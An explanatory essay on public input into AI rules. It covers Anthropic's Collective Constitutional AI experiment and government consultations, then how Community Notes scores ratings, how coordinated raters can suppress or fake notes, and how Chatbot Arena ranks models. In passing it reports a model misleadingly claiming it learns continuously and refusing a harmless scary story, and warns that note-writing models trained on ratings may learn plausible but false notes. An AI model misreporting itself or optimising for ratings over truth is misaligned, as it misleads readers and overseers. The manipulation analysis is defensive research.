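The weight given to different data in training may have mattered more than many of the principles. Early versions of the models answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful earlier responses. Staff fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. Participants did not vote on the weighting, which Anthropic says mattered much more than the team had expected.

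### How the selection rule treated minorities

To choose among the 275 statements, staff used a bridging rule. Software first sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was then

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About three quarters of all participants agree with it, so it would easily win a majority vote, but its score is 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). Staff set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. A statement could pass with the agreement of about 85% of each group, or of all of one group and 72% of the other.

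This scoring protects the smaller group from the larger one, but only if the software identifies them as groups. If 5% of each group are blind, and all of them object to a statement that everyone else likes, the statement still scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily.

People outside the sample have no vote. Only Americans voted on the public constitution, and it has no principle about respecting non-Western perspectives, although the staff had included this idea in their example statements. Anthropic's own constitution has four principles about not offending non-Western or less industrialised cultures. However, a broad public doesn't always neglect minorities. The participants wanted answers to be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list did not specifically mention.

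The rule also favours statements too vague to dispute. The 75 principles in the public constitution include choosing the response that is "most acceptable" and the one with "the most good qualities". The rule eliminated both a statement putting the common good above individual rights and one putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues take the low polarisation as a sign of common ground. They are probably partly right, but people who agree that an AI system should be respectful may still disagree about what respect requires. Vague principles may also do less to shape a model. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, earlier research found that a few general principles make an assistant relatively harmless, while specific ones help to steer the finer details of its behaviour.

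Principles can also conflict. One in the public list favours going along with a user's questions "without filter", while another prohibits encouraging unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who work out the full meaning of a rule by applying it to varied cases. This suggests asking the public to judge particular answers as well as principles, which Huang and colleagues propose for future work.

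### What changed in the model

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. Human raters compared the models in conversation, and the researchers converted the raters' choices into Elo scores, which rate competitors by their results in head-to-head contests.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
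| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The paper's abstract calls the two models equivalent on all of these, but its text describes the gap in harmlessness as barely statistically significant. By the usual Elo formula, a 22-point lead means raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's list about 53% of the time, so the gap was small.

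The public model's advantage was lower social bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ to check whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the context doesn't settle the answer to a question. The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

Another test compared the models' opinions with Americans' survey answers. The public model's match was two or three percentage points lower for every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. People with strong views may still want a chatbot that keeps out of politics, so a lower match need not be a failure.

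Some answers closely reflected the lists of principles. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. The public model also refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles was to choose the "least scary" response.

The experiment compared two lists, so it can't show whether the way each list was written made a difference. Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same reduction in bias by putting more emphasis on objectivity themselves. The study also had only one model per list, so it can't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training. No test directly measured whether the models obeyed their constitutions, and *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

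### What reached released models

Both models were for research only, but Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) also report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that one clause from the experiment was used to train a deployed model. Participants had been told on the voting page that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes" of a leading AI laboratory, and they did play a small one.

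In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, 79-page constitution for Claude. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says it published the document partly to get useful public feedback. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) objects that the new constitution neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor incorporates any of its lessons. He concludes that the product side of the company ignored what its researchers had shown. The disability principle in Claude 3 is an exception, though a single clause is a small result from 1,127 statements.

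Other companies have also experimented with public input. Ovadya and colleagues mention OpenAI's grant programme Democratic Inputs to AI, Google DeepMind's STELA project and Meta's Community Forums. Meta's forums try to assemble a representative group of people, but the group's conclusions only inform the company's policies and product decisions. Ovadya and colleagues regard such efforts as imperfect first steps that give companies practice.

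### How much power, and at which stage

Ovadya and colleagues propose six Democracy Levels to make claims of democratic control easier to check. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | How the rules on persuasion come about |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | The company asks the public when it chooses, then interprets the recommendations as it sees fit |
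| L2 | A democratic process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| L3 | The rules are binding, unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible |
| L4 | A set condition, such as the planned deployment of a new model, automatically starts a binding process |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

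On this scale, Collective Constitutional AI was L1. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, rewrite and accept or reject the public's statements. The same vote with a binding commitment to adopt the result could have been L3. Much of the difference between these levels is in what the company promises before the vote.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts, is at L4 when it rules on a single post but only at L1 when it gives broader policy opinions. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, which shows that a body can have power without being representative.

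Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend moving every decision to L5. They warn that a process could bind a company to a bad decision if its participants are ill-informed or unrepresentative, or if it is open to manipulation. An organisation should therefore check the quality of the process, its own ability to carry out the result, and whether the public knows about and accepts the arrangement. They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has large effects that the people affected cannot easily avoid.

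In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look at where in a model's development the public has a say. They define collective control by who takes part at which stages, which design choices are open to participants, and how their input affects the outcome. Voting on a constitution covers only one late stage, after somebody has decided whether to build the system, what data to collect, how to label it, which type of model to use and what to train it to do.

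Bachmann and colleagues analyse these decisions with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. An organiser can use the theory to state a property that a fair procedure should have and check whether a given procedure has it. The theory also distinguishes between kinds of decision. Labelling data can be a case of epistemic voting, where there is a right answer to find, as in Condorcet's theorem. Dividing a fixed amount of training data among languages would be a portioning problem, which means deciding how large a share each language gets.

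Choosing 75 principles resembles a multi-winner election, like electing a parliament. A rule that aims at proportional representation would give a united 4% of the voters about three of the 75 places. Group-aware consensus may give them none, because a principle needs wide agreement to pass. Consensus seems the better aim when every principle will apply to everyone, but it gives a small group no guaranteed place for the one rule that it needs. (Either procedure would also have to cope with people who vote strategically.)

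This kind of theory cannot determine who should take part or how much weight each group should have. Bachmann and colleagues suggest leaving those questions to a deliberative council with expert advisers.

### Government consultations in three countries

Governments face the same problem when they write rules for AI. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. They examined who responded and looked for signs of the comments in what the governments published next. The rates per million in this table are based on approximate populations.

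| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models whose weights anyone can download | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Submissions per million residents | About 1 | About 1.4 | About 19 |
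| Main sources | Individuals 74%, firms 9% | Academia 58%, private sector 25% | Individuals 36%, firms 24% of the 447 made public |
| Trace in the outcome | The report mentioned the consultation but did not show how comments influenced it | The final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content | An interim response linked comments to planned measures |

None of the three governments advertised widely. The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. Australia allowed two months and also held roundtables and an online town hall, which may partly explain its higher turnout. Aaronson and Moreno suggest turnout was also higher because a royal commission reported during the same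 period on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded welfare repayments.

The 326 American comments may have included most of the useful technical arguments, but they could not show what Americans in general wanted. AI-written comments can also easily distort counts this low.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions. The published document doesn't highlight any changes that came from the consultation, so people outside the ministry can't easily check this claim.

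Australia did better. Its interim response cited particular submissions, and the government set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards, in line with calls for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still judge all three governments unresponsive, because none really changed its policies after hearing the comments. That seems harsh on Australia, although the expert group lasted only until September 2024. It is also hard to prove whether comments influenced policy. Officials may adopt a suggested measure they had already planned, or drop a bad idea after reading a comment and never mention it.

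### The dispute over consultation without power

Supporters of public input argue that it makes rules broader and more legitimate. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about values may still accept principles that come from a fair procedure. The experiment gives some support to the claim about breadth, since only about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. It did not test legitimacy, which would have required asking people who had not taken part whether they accepted the result.

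Critics reply that an organisation can use a consultation to justify decisions it has already made. Abiri distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, because publishing a constitution does not make its authors answerable to the people it affects. In what he calls Public Constitutional AI, the public would take part directly in drafting the documents that govern AI training, and public institutions would have authority over those documents. He does not specify the exact form of those institutions.

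Abiri also points out that Anthropic's constitution does not cover all of its models. The company has said that models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's demand for unrestricted use of Claude, ruling out its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Abiri, the limits that mattered in that dispute were in a contract. So even if the public had written the whole constitution, that would not have settled how the military could use Claude.

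The charge of giving cover is strongest where an organisation invites comments, publishes no reasons and presents the result as the public's choice. It is weaker against Huang and colleagues, who published their data and warned against treating their participants as the voice of the American public. People with no power to decide a rule can still improve it with their advice, as the disability principle suggests, but they may stop offering advice if it seems to change nothing. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which only 32% of people thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

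Some decisions also need knowledge that most participants lack. Anthropic's constitution tells the model not to give the impression of medical authority. The public constitution has no such principle, though one of the staff's example statements warned against posing as a source of official medical or legal advice. One public principle favoured answers that show learning from mistakes. When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it learned continuously. This was misleading because a model of this kind does not keep learning from its conversations. An engineer reviewing the list of principles might have foreseen the problem.

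The public could set aims and limits while experts choose the means. Bachmann and colleagues note that most people cannot choose between model architectures but can have views on how explainable a system should be or how much environmental damage is acceptable. They also fear that developers will use technical arguments to override the public. An L2 process offers some protection because experts can block a harmful or unworkable rule only on grounds that the company set before it knew the result.

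Making public decisions binding also carries a risk, because a rule may become outdated. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi argues that it is too early to make Claude's constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. The scheme from Ovadya and colleagues allows for this by letting a decision bind a company for a fixed term, such as two years, or until a model passes a particular test.

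## Community Notes: combining ratings from opposed camps, and how they can be gamed

In Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter), and other volunteers rate them. Like the rule that selected principles for Anthropic's public constitution, the system rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. It checks posts rather than AI models, but it is relevant here because X publishes both the code and the ratings, so outsiders can measure how well this form of open oversight works and how easily people can manipulate it.

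In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings from 1.15 million contributors, which was everything X had released by March 2025. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, and Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States when it did so.

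### How ratings become a published note

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading proposes a note, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Software then fits a formula to all the ratings on the site:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | The rating that the formula predicts rater u will give note n |
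| μ | The general tendency of contributors to rate notes as helpful |
| i_u | How lenient this rater is compared with others |
| i_n | How helpful people find this note, whatever their viewpoint |
| f_u | The rater's viewpoint, as a position on a line with zero in the middle |
| f_n | The note's leaning on the same line |

The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note lean the same way, because the product of two positive or two negative numbers is positive. It lowers the prediction when they lean in opposite directions.

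The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, so contributors who tend to rate notes the same way end up near each other on the line. In the United States, the line largely matches party politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative f_n, while 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one.

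A note appears publicly if its i_n is above a threshold, typically 0.40 according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says the note's leaning must also be between −0.5 and 0.5. Notes without a clear verdict stay in Needs More Ratings, where only contributors can see them.

### Why one camp's support is not enough

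To see how the formula separates popularity from agreement, suppose 100 people rate a note, which is close to the average number of raters. Half the population sits at +0.5 on the line and half at −0.5, and μ and each person's leniency are both 0.17. A Helpful rating counts as 1, which leaves 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66 for the note's own two numbers to account for.

The software chooses those numbers to keep prediction errors small, but it also applies a penalty to large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n (0.15 against 0.03), so where a shared viewpoint could account for the support, the fit relies mostly on that explanation. With the raters' own numbers held fixed, the results are:

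| Who rates the note, and how | Leaning (f_n) | Helpfulness (i_n) | Does it appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at +0.5, all Helpful | 0.69 | 0.28 | No |
| 50 people at +0.5, Helpful; 50 at −0.5, Not Helpful | 0.89 | 0.14 | No |
| 50 people at +0.5 and 50 at −0.5, all Helpful | 0 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 96 people at +0.5 and 4 at −0.5, all Helpful | 0.41 | 0.41 | Yes, narrowly |

The calculation amounts to drawing a straight line through points on a graph, with viewpoint along the bottom and rating up the side. The slope of the line is f_n, and its height at viewpoint zero is i_n. The score therefore estimates how someone midway between the camps would rate the note.

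If all the ratings come from one side, they provide little information about the height in the middle, and the penalties keep the note's score low. Recruiting more people from that side barely helps. In this example, even a million could not raise the score above 0.30. Under a plain majority vote, by contrast, a bloc can win just by being large enough.

Just four Helpful ratings from the other side are enough to lift the note over the threshold, because they show that the line is fairly flat. That conclusion is sensible if the four raters usually disagree with the other 96, but the formula gives the same result if the ratings come from accounts that only appear to disagree.

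### What published notes achieve

Research on notes that did appear is mostly encouraging. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, summarise the main results:

- **Accuracy.** Allen and colleagues examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate.
- **Spread.** Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached. Chuai and colleagues put the average reduction in the spread of misleading posts at 62%.
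- **Deletion.** Chuai and colleagues also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.
- **Trust.** Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted notes written for a particular post more than general warnings about misinformation.

The accuracy figure comes from one subject on which good sources are easy to find, so it may not hold for notes on a war or an election. Truong and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about how notes affect the spread of posts, especially in the first hours after a post appears and for posts by influential users.

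Those first hours matter because notes arrive late. Notes that reached Helpful status between January and March 2025 took a median of 15 hours and 17 minutes from the original post to do so. If three quarters of a post's reposts happen before its note appears, a 46% cut in the remaining quarter reduces the total by only about 12%.

### Why most notes never appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12% of the notes calling a post misleading became public. Contributors agreed that another 3% were unhelpful and never reached a verdict on the remaining 85%. Only 17% of posts for which at least five users had requested a note received one that became public.

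Notes about elections did worse than other notes in all four elections studied. The comparison covers notes from a month before each vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes that appeared | All notes that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation appeared. Few people of any political persuasion defend a scam, but an accurate correction of a candidate's claim may still annoy half the raters. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore attribute the weakness to the design, because a rule that publishes only what both camps accept will publish least on the topics where they disagree most.

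These percentages don't show how many good notes the rule withheld. Some election notes are partisan arguments that deserve to fail, and the study did not check the accuracy of each one. A study cited by Truong and colleagues gives better evidence of lost corrections. It found that for 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes, users were never shown those notes.

A recent count suggests the problem continues. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked at 189 posts repeating false claims about the American midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that only 13 had a visible note. NewsGuard chose posts that matched its own database of debunked claims, so the sample shows how the system handles well-known falsehoods about one election, not how it performs in general.

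In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a post in the newsletter Agents of Influence, the researcher Renée DiResta describes a false story about a politician's health that drew more than a hundred proposed notes on posts by influential accounts. When she checked, about 2% of the notes had reached Helpful status. She also found that raters often rejected notes that explained the background to a rumour instead of answering its narrow factual claim.

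Whether a platform should accept this depends partly on the alternative. A professional fact-checker can publish a correction that one camp hates, but that camp may not believe it. DiResta supports Community Notes because it can reach people who distrust institutions. Meta's Oversight Board does not consider it an adequate replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. A platform could use both if it paid fact-checkers.

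### Notes drafted by AI and rated by people

One response to the shortage of timely notes is to let AI systems write them. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that people and language models should both submit notes, but only people should rate them. They argued that trust in a note comes from the people who judge it, so who wrote it matters less. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X.

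They also proposed using the ratings to train the language models that write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A separate model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a draft, and the system would calculate the draft's likely i_n from those predictions. The language models would then learn to write notes with a high predicted i_n.

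X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. A new writer must first pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes, for instance that at least 95% of them contain working links. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated Helpful − notes rated Not Helpful) / all notes that count

A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. (Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict do not count.) These limits stop developers from flooding raters with poor drafts.

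The change has been large. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes appearing each day had risen by 86% by September 2026. Most of the AI notes come from the Community Writer, which X's own team runs. In June 2026 it produced:

| Community Writer's share, June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes that appeared | 52% |
| Views of notes that appeared | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

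An outside count found a similar AI share, with a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* attributing 50% of X's notes to eight bots.

The Community Writer uses few ratings because it avoids posts unlikely to end up with a public note and deletes drafts that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three or four. This saves volunteers' time, but it may also steer AI notes away from the disputed subjects on which notes are already scarce. DiResta's AI writer, for example, specialised in election rumours, where notes seldom succeed, so it began writing about health as well to improve its record. Its notes on subjects such as the causes of body odour did well, while those on the safety of COVID vaccines got a hostile reception.

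Human writers still matter, since 30% of the posts with a public note in June had no AI draft. Another 42% had no human draft. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note on those posts and felt no need to write another. Human writers may instead be losing interest because AI usually drafts a note first, one of the risks that Li and colleagues had raised. The figures fit either explanation.

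#### Are the AI notes any good?

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. A smaller share of the AI notes appeared publicly (13% against 18%), but they were at an unfair disadvantage. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes).

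Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. They then compared the notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes again had a higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many notes would have appeared was not statistically significant.

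People can rate a note as helpful even if it is false. Li and colleagues warned that a model trained for high ratings might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. The Community Writer is trained this way, and Miller and colleagues, who all work for X's owner, evaluate it by ratings, views and speed. The finding that 97% of notes were accurate dates from before AI writers joined. An independent check of a random sample of recent AI notes would be more informative than another comparison of ratings.

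The larger supply of notes also gives volunteers more to rate. If they spread the same number of ratings over more notes, fewer people decide each note's verdict, and notes with few ratings tend to be easier to manipulate.

### How a hostile minority can suppress good notes

Manipulation is hard to study in X's real data because nobody knows which notes were truly helpful or which raters were honest. Truong and colleagues therefore used a simulation. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true helpfulness and leaning, and generated about 1.8 million ratings. The number of ratings per person and per note followed the pattern on X. They then ran X's published algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the notes' true helpfulness.

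In an ideal test, where 2,000 raters each judged all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. It did much worse when most people rated only a few notes, as happens in practice, even though every rater was honest. Truong and colleagues found that it then withheld more than 40% of helpful notes across the settings they varied, and 30–40% in their most favourable baseline. When raters differed greatly in leniency, it withheld more than 80%.

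The system also published unhelpful notes, which made up almost 80% of published notes when the notes themselves were strongly polarised. That setting was extreme, and a note can count as unhelpful here by falling just short of the threshold, so the figure doesn't mean that four out of five published notes would be false.

Truong and colleagues then added hostile raters who marked helpful notes as Not Helpful. When these raters made up about 12% of the population and attacked every helpful note, no helpful notes appeared. The algorithm has a filter that removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final verdicts. But once there are enough hostile raters, they change the verdicts to match their own ratings, so the filter no longer detects them.

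A group that attacked only notes with one leaning suppressed every helpful note on that side once it reached about 20% of raters, and left the other side almost untouched. In populations that were already polarised, or whose members chose which notes to rate according to their leaning, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

Bridging does not protect notes from suppression much better than a plain majority vote, which a bloc of 16.7% of voters can overturn when honest voters are right 60% of the time. Because bridging requires agreement between camps, each camp has something close to a veto, so one side can stop a note much more easily than it can publish one by itself, which is hard.

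Five percent of the 821,250 contributors who had rated at least ten notes by March 2025 is about 41,000 people, so suppressing one side's notes across the whole site would take a very large operation. A group that concentrated on a few posts would need far fewer accounts, because its influence depends on its share of the people who rate those notes.

The simulation unrealistically assumes that hostile raters know exactly which notes are helpful enough to publish. The biases it assigns to honest raters are guesses, and it uses X's basic publication rule. The results are therefore better evidence that the algorithm can fail in these ways than of how often it does. Suppression may also do lasting harm. Truong and colleagues cite research showing that authors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, and that the share of authors still active six months after their first note fell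 from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

### How agreement between camps can be faked

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a small group could make a poor note appear. The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so one person can control accounts that appear to belong to opposed camps. If those accounts all support the same note, the algorithm counts this as agreement between people who disagree, which the researchers call synthetic consensus.

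They tested the idea offline on X's real data from January 2025. For each note less than two weeks old, they calculated how many extra ratings it would take to raise its i_n above 0.40. They did this once for the range of viewpoints their simulated accounts had acquired, and once for the wider range found among real contributors.

| Notes with a starting score below | Could pass with fewer than 10 extra ratings (range reached in simulation) | Same, with the wider range |
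|---|---|---|
| −0.05, where X classes a note as Not Helpful | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13, the lowest quarter of notes | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24, the lower half of notes | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40, all notes short of the threshold | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The often-quoted figure of 10.7% is thus an upper estimate for notes with below-average scores, and 7.0% is closer to what the simulated accounts could achieve. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from an attack of this size. Notes with middling scores were the most exposed, and many of them had not won enough support. Some of these may be accurate, so raising one would not always spread a falsehood.

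A Not Helpful rating can also raise a note's score. If a person at +1 who rates the note Not Helpful replaces one of the 100 supporters at +0.5 in the earlier example, the line tilts down toward that end, and its height in the middle rises from 0.28 to about 0.31. This happens only when the existing raters are bunched together on one side and the new one is further out in the same direction. It is a flaw in the scoring even if nobody exploits it, because an honest critic can unintentionally help the note.

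### What an attack costs, and the filter X added

To find out which defences would help most, Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost of changing the verdict on a single note:

C = c_m + (n_v × n_a × c_a) + (n_v × c_v)

Here c_m is the one-off cost of the software, c_a the cost of keeping an account, and c_v the cost of casting a rating. The number of ratings that must count is n_v, and n_a is the number of accounts needed for each of them. Their estimates are almost nothing for software, $3 a month for an account (the price of a cheap phone plan, since X requires a verified number) and 5 cents for a rating. With ten ratings and one account for each, the total is

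C = $0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50.

Accounts make up nearly all of this cost. Stricter identity checks would raise it, but would also keep out some honest contributors. A higher threshold would require more ratings, but fewer good notes would appear, and they would appear later. If X stopped publishing its data, the attack would be harder to plan, but outside researchers could not find weaknesses like this one.

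Selvam and colleagues preferred to raise n_a, the number of accounts an attacker needs per rating. Suppose X picks a random 1% of contributors for each note and compares their verdict with everybody else's. An attacker can't predict which accounts X will pick, and on average needs 100 accounts to get one into the sample. Ten ratings in the sample then take 1,000 accounts, which raises the cost a hundredfold, to about $3,000. Honest contributors do no extra work, and everyone can still rate any note.

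The *population-sample filter* that X deployed applies the same principle slightly differently. Some ratings come from people who happened to see a note or went looking for it. Others come from contributors whom X asked, through a notification or a feed of notes that need ratings. The filter recalculates the note's score using only the ratings that X asked for. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note does not appear. Accounts that seek out a particular note to rate therefore lose much of their influence.

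The 1% figure is illustrative, so the hundredfold increase was not measured on the deployed filter. The estimate also assumes that an attacker still needs ten ratings in the sample, but a small sample contains fewer honest ratings, so fewer false ones might be enough to sway it. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the filter can only keep a note from appearing and cannot restore a good note that hostile raters have voted down.

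#### How far to trust the $30 figure

The $30 is the price of beating the core formula alone, and the calculation leaves out X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can discard their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and holds a note back if the result is too low. A note also needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the line, although faked agreement would usually include those.

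These safeguards matter most for an attacker who wants to influence many notes. Reusing accounts reduces the number the attacker needs, but it also makes the pattern easier to detect. Accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate notes, so an attacker cannot respond to a crisis with newly created accounts.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else rates the note during the attack. Once a note appears on X, it attracts more ratings, and honest contributors may soon push it back below the threshold. Even so, a false note on the eve of an election might need only a few hours to do harm. Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. For example, the researchers added one rating at a time, choosing the best available at each step, and a better combination might need fewer ratings.

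Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, X's owner, and the lead author was an intern there, which gives them a commercial reason to present the problem as solved. But they published an unflattering result about their own system, and X released the filter's code, so others can test it.

### A suspected case in a real election

The best real-world evidence of manipulation involves suppressing notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to his Conservative Party. They repeatedly submitted statements that no note was needed, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they were protecting. Two of the accounts were active almost only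 during the election.

Notes on 84 posts lost their public status at a higher rate than usual. This may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. The five accounts were far less than 5% of all raters, but they targeted notes that were already public, some of which may have been barely above the threshold. X keeps a published note visible until its score falls slightly below that threshold (in some cases to 0.39 instead of 0.40), but this gives little protection against even a few determined raters.

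It is unclear how much the group achieved. Notes on partisan posts often lose support without any organised effort, and some of the group's attempts failed. Its arguments were sometimes right, so a few of the notes may have deserved removal. Nobody has established who ran the accounts, so they may have belonged to five sincere campaigners or to one person carrying out a small Sybil attack.

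## Public votes that rank AI models, and how they can be rigged

On Chatbot Arena, a free public website, visitors judge AI models by choosing between two answers, and their choices are turned into a ranking. Unlike Community Notes, the site doesn't require agreement between opposing camps. Researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which was renamed Arena in January 2026.

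### From votes to scores

A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models that the site has picked and labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore fitted the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one score and predicts results from the gap between two scores. On the usual scale for such rankings, the formula is

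P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A) / 400)),

where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. Suppose A wins 60 of its 100 comparisons with B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the gap that fits this record is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. With many models, software looks for the set of scores that makes the whole record of votes most probable.

Two models can be ranked against each other without being compared directly. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 60 of 100 with a third model, C, then A's lead over C is about 141 points, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. The ranking therefore needs far fewer votes, but a vote between B and C also changes A's lead over C.

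Giving each model a single score is a simplification, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that the assumption behind it fails when models closely resemble each other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that voters' standards also rise over time, so they may judge an unchanged model more harshly a year later.

The gaps near the top are small. In mid-November 2026, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1526 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1522. By the formula, voters would prefer Carbon to Argon 50.6% of the time, and the two are tied within the margins of error (10 and 5 points). Even the model in 24th place, with 1485 points, should win about 44% of its comparisons with Carbon.

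### Why people use the ranking

Most tests of language models are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Chiang and colleagues point out that these questions can end up in a model's training data, and that many real tasks have no single right answer. Arena's visitors bring new questions every day and judge the answers by whatever matters to them. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages, though 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters. By August 2026 the text ranking covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*.

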